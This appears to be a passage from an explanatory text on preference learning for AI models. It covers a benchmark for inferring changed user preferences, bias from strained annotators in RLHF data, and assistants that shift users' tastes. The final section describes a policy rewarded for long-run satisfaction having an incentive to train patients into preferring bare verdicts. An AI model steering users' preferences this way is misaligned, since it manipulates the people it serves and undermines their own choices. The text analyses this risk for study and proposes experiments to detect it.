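PEARL needs new ratings before it can adapt, but sometimes the conversation contains an earlier clue that preferences have changed. A patient who has always chosen plain answers might mention that she has just finished her first week as a ward nurse. She will probably want more detail from now on, even if she never says so.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make such inferences. It contains six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. Life events change some of the users' preferences, and the users mention the events without stating the new preference. Each of the 4,245 questions asks which of five responses suits the user now. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference.

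The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, so the most appealing response is often wrong.

When models erred on changed preferences, they chose the outdated response 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong options. Li and colleagues treat this as the characteristic failure, but the rate varied with which of three language models had generated the conversations and questions. It was 38.2% on those from OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on those from the other two. The models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty has little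 to do with change.

A smaller experiment isolates the failure to update more clearly. On 200 questions about changed preferences, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help (27.0% and 58.0%). When those conversations also included one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points. The models were much better at using a stated change than at inferring one from an event. People found the inference easier. When shown the old preference and what the user had said about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

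Memory tools did not solve the problem. The same two models scored 21.5% and 42.0% when they first wrote notes on the relevant conversations and were instructed to record changed preferences. The in-context method of Sun and colleagues would avoid retraining the reward model whenever tastes change, but it also requires choices made after the change. The assistant could ask the new nurse whether she now wants more detail and store her answer with its date.

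To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an upcoming event and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This probably overstates the effect of the events, because ratings also move by chance. The estimate leaves out people whose event didn't happen, and their ratings could have shown how much movement occurs without it.

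### The state of the rater

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that sustained strain on annotators can affect the reward in a consistent way.

Let p₀ be the probability that annotators in their normal state choose response A. Suppose strain raises this probability by δ, and a share f of the choices come from annotators under strain. The pooled probability is then

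p₀ + f · δ

With p₀ = 50%, f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, it is 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 where there should be none. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives response A 56% of the time. This change is small for one pair, but if strain makes annotators favour the same kind of response, such as instant and unconditional reassurance, to many prompts, training pushes the policy toward that kind of response on all of them.

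Hiring more annotators under the same conditions does not remove the shift. The effects would average out as the data grew if annotators' states varied independently around normal, but shared conditions keep f · δ at 3 points however many people are rating. Shared conditions can also make the shift harder to detect. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, and provide only as much information as 48 independent people. The standard error of the choice rate is then about 7 percentage points, so a 3-point shift would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

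All these values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure δ, f or the correlation in any preference dataset. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material all day. It is still unknown whether people who rank chatbot answers experience similar strain, and whether it changes what they choose. The claim that strained annotators prefer unconditional reassurance is also a hypothesis.

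A proposed audit would use annotator IDs and timestamps to check whether choices shift as a session goes on, or after a run of prompts about self-harm or abuse. Without IDs, a developer can still look for sudden shifts in the pooled choices. New rating instructions or a new version of the model could also cause such shifts, so the audit has to account for when those changes were made. LMArena's public data groups votes by session, which would allow a first test of fatigue, although the site's visitors are volunteers who can stop whenever they like.

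The test needs prompts in random order. If annotators always rate the distressing conversations last, the developer cannot separate the effect of a long session from the effect of the subject. Randomising the order also lets the developer remove the shift when scoring. If choices do change during a session, the later ones are not necessarily worse. Someone who has read forty answers about drug interactions may have become better at spotting a wrong one. A pharmacist could check a sample of early and late choices to see which are more accurate.

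### Preferences that the assistant has changed

The assistant itself may also change people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe this with a reward R_θ(s, a, s′), where a is the system's action, s and s′ are the situations before and after it, and θ stands for the person's current preferences. Ordinary training problems keep θ fixed, but in theirs it can change, and the system's actions can influence how.

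The same dilemma as with flattery arises when preferences change over months. Suppose an assistant gives patients only verdicts for a year, and they lose the habit of reading explanations and come to prefer verdicts. If the developer optimises for the long run by rewarding satisfaction at the end of that year, the policy has an incentive to cause the change. Scoring by the patients' original preferences removes that incentive, but it also ignores the new preferences of people who changed for good reasons of their own, such as the new nurse who now wants more detail.

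Retraining on recent choices can create a feedback loop even if the developer never optimises for the long run. If a choice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 each month, then after a policy has been in use for seven months, choices made under it carry more than half of the total weight. If the policy has made people used to verdicts, the next reward model will favour verdicts more strongly, and so will the next policy. Discounting older choices faster tracks real changes in preferences better, but it also speeds up this loop.

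The dates of the choices don't distinguish the two kinds of change, because in both the person chooses differently than before. An experiment can at least show whether the assistant is a cause. The developer gives randomly chosen users a policy that explains more, while the rest keep receiving verdicts. After some months, both groups compare the same pairs of answers. A change like the nurse's would appear in both groups, so if the group that received verdicts prefers them more strongly than the other group does, the policy produced the difference.

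The developer must still decide whether the change is welcome. Patients who now ask for sources may also have learned to do so from the assistant, and few people would want to train that preference away. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their average or something else, and answer that it depends on why the person changed. If the assistant caused the change, the developer could show users both kinds of answer again, explain what each is good for, and let them choose which to receive from then on.
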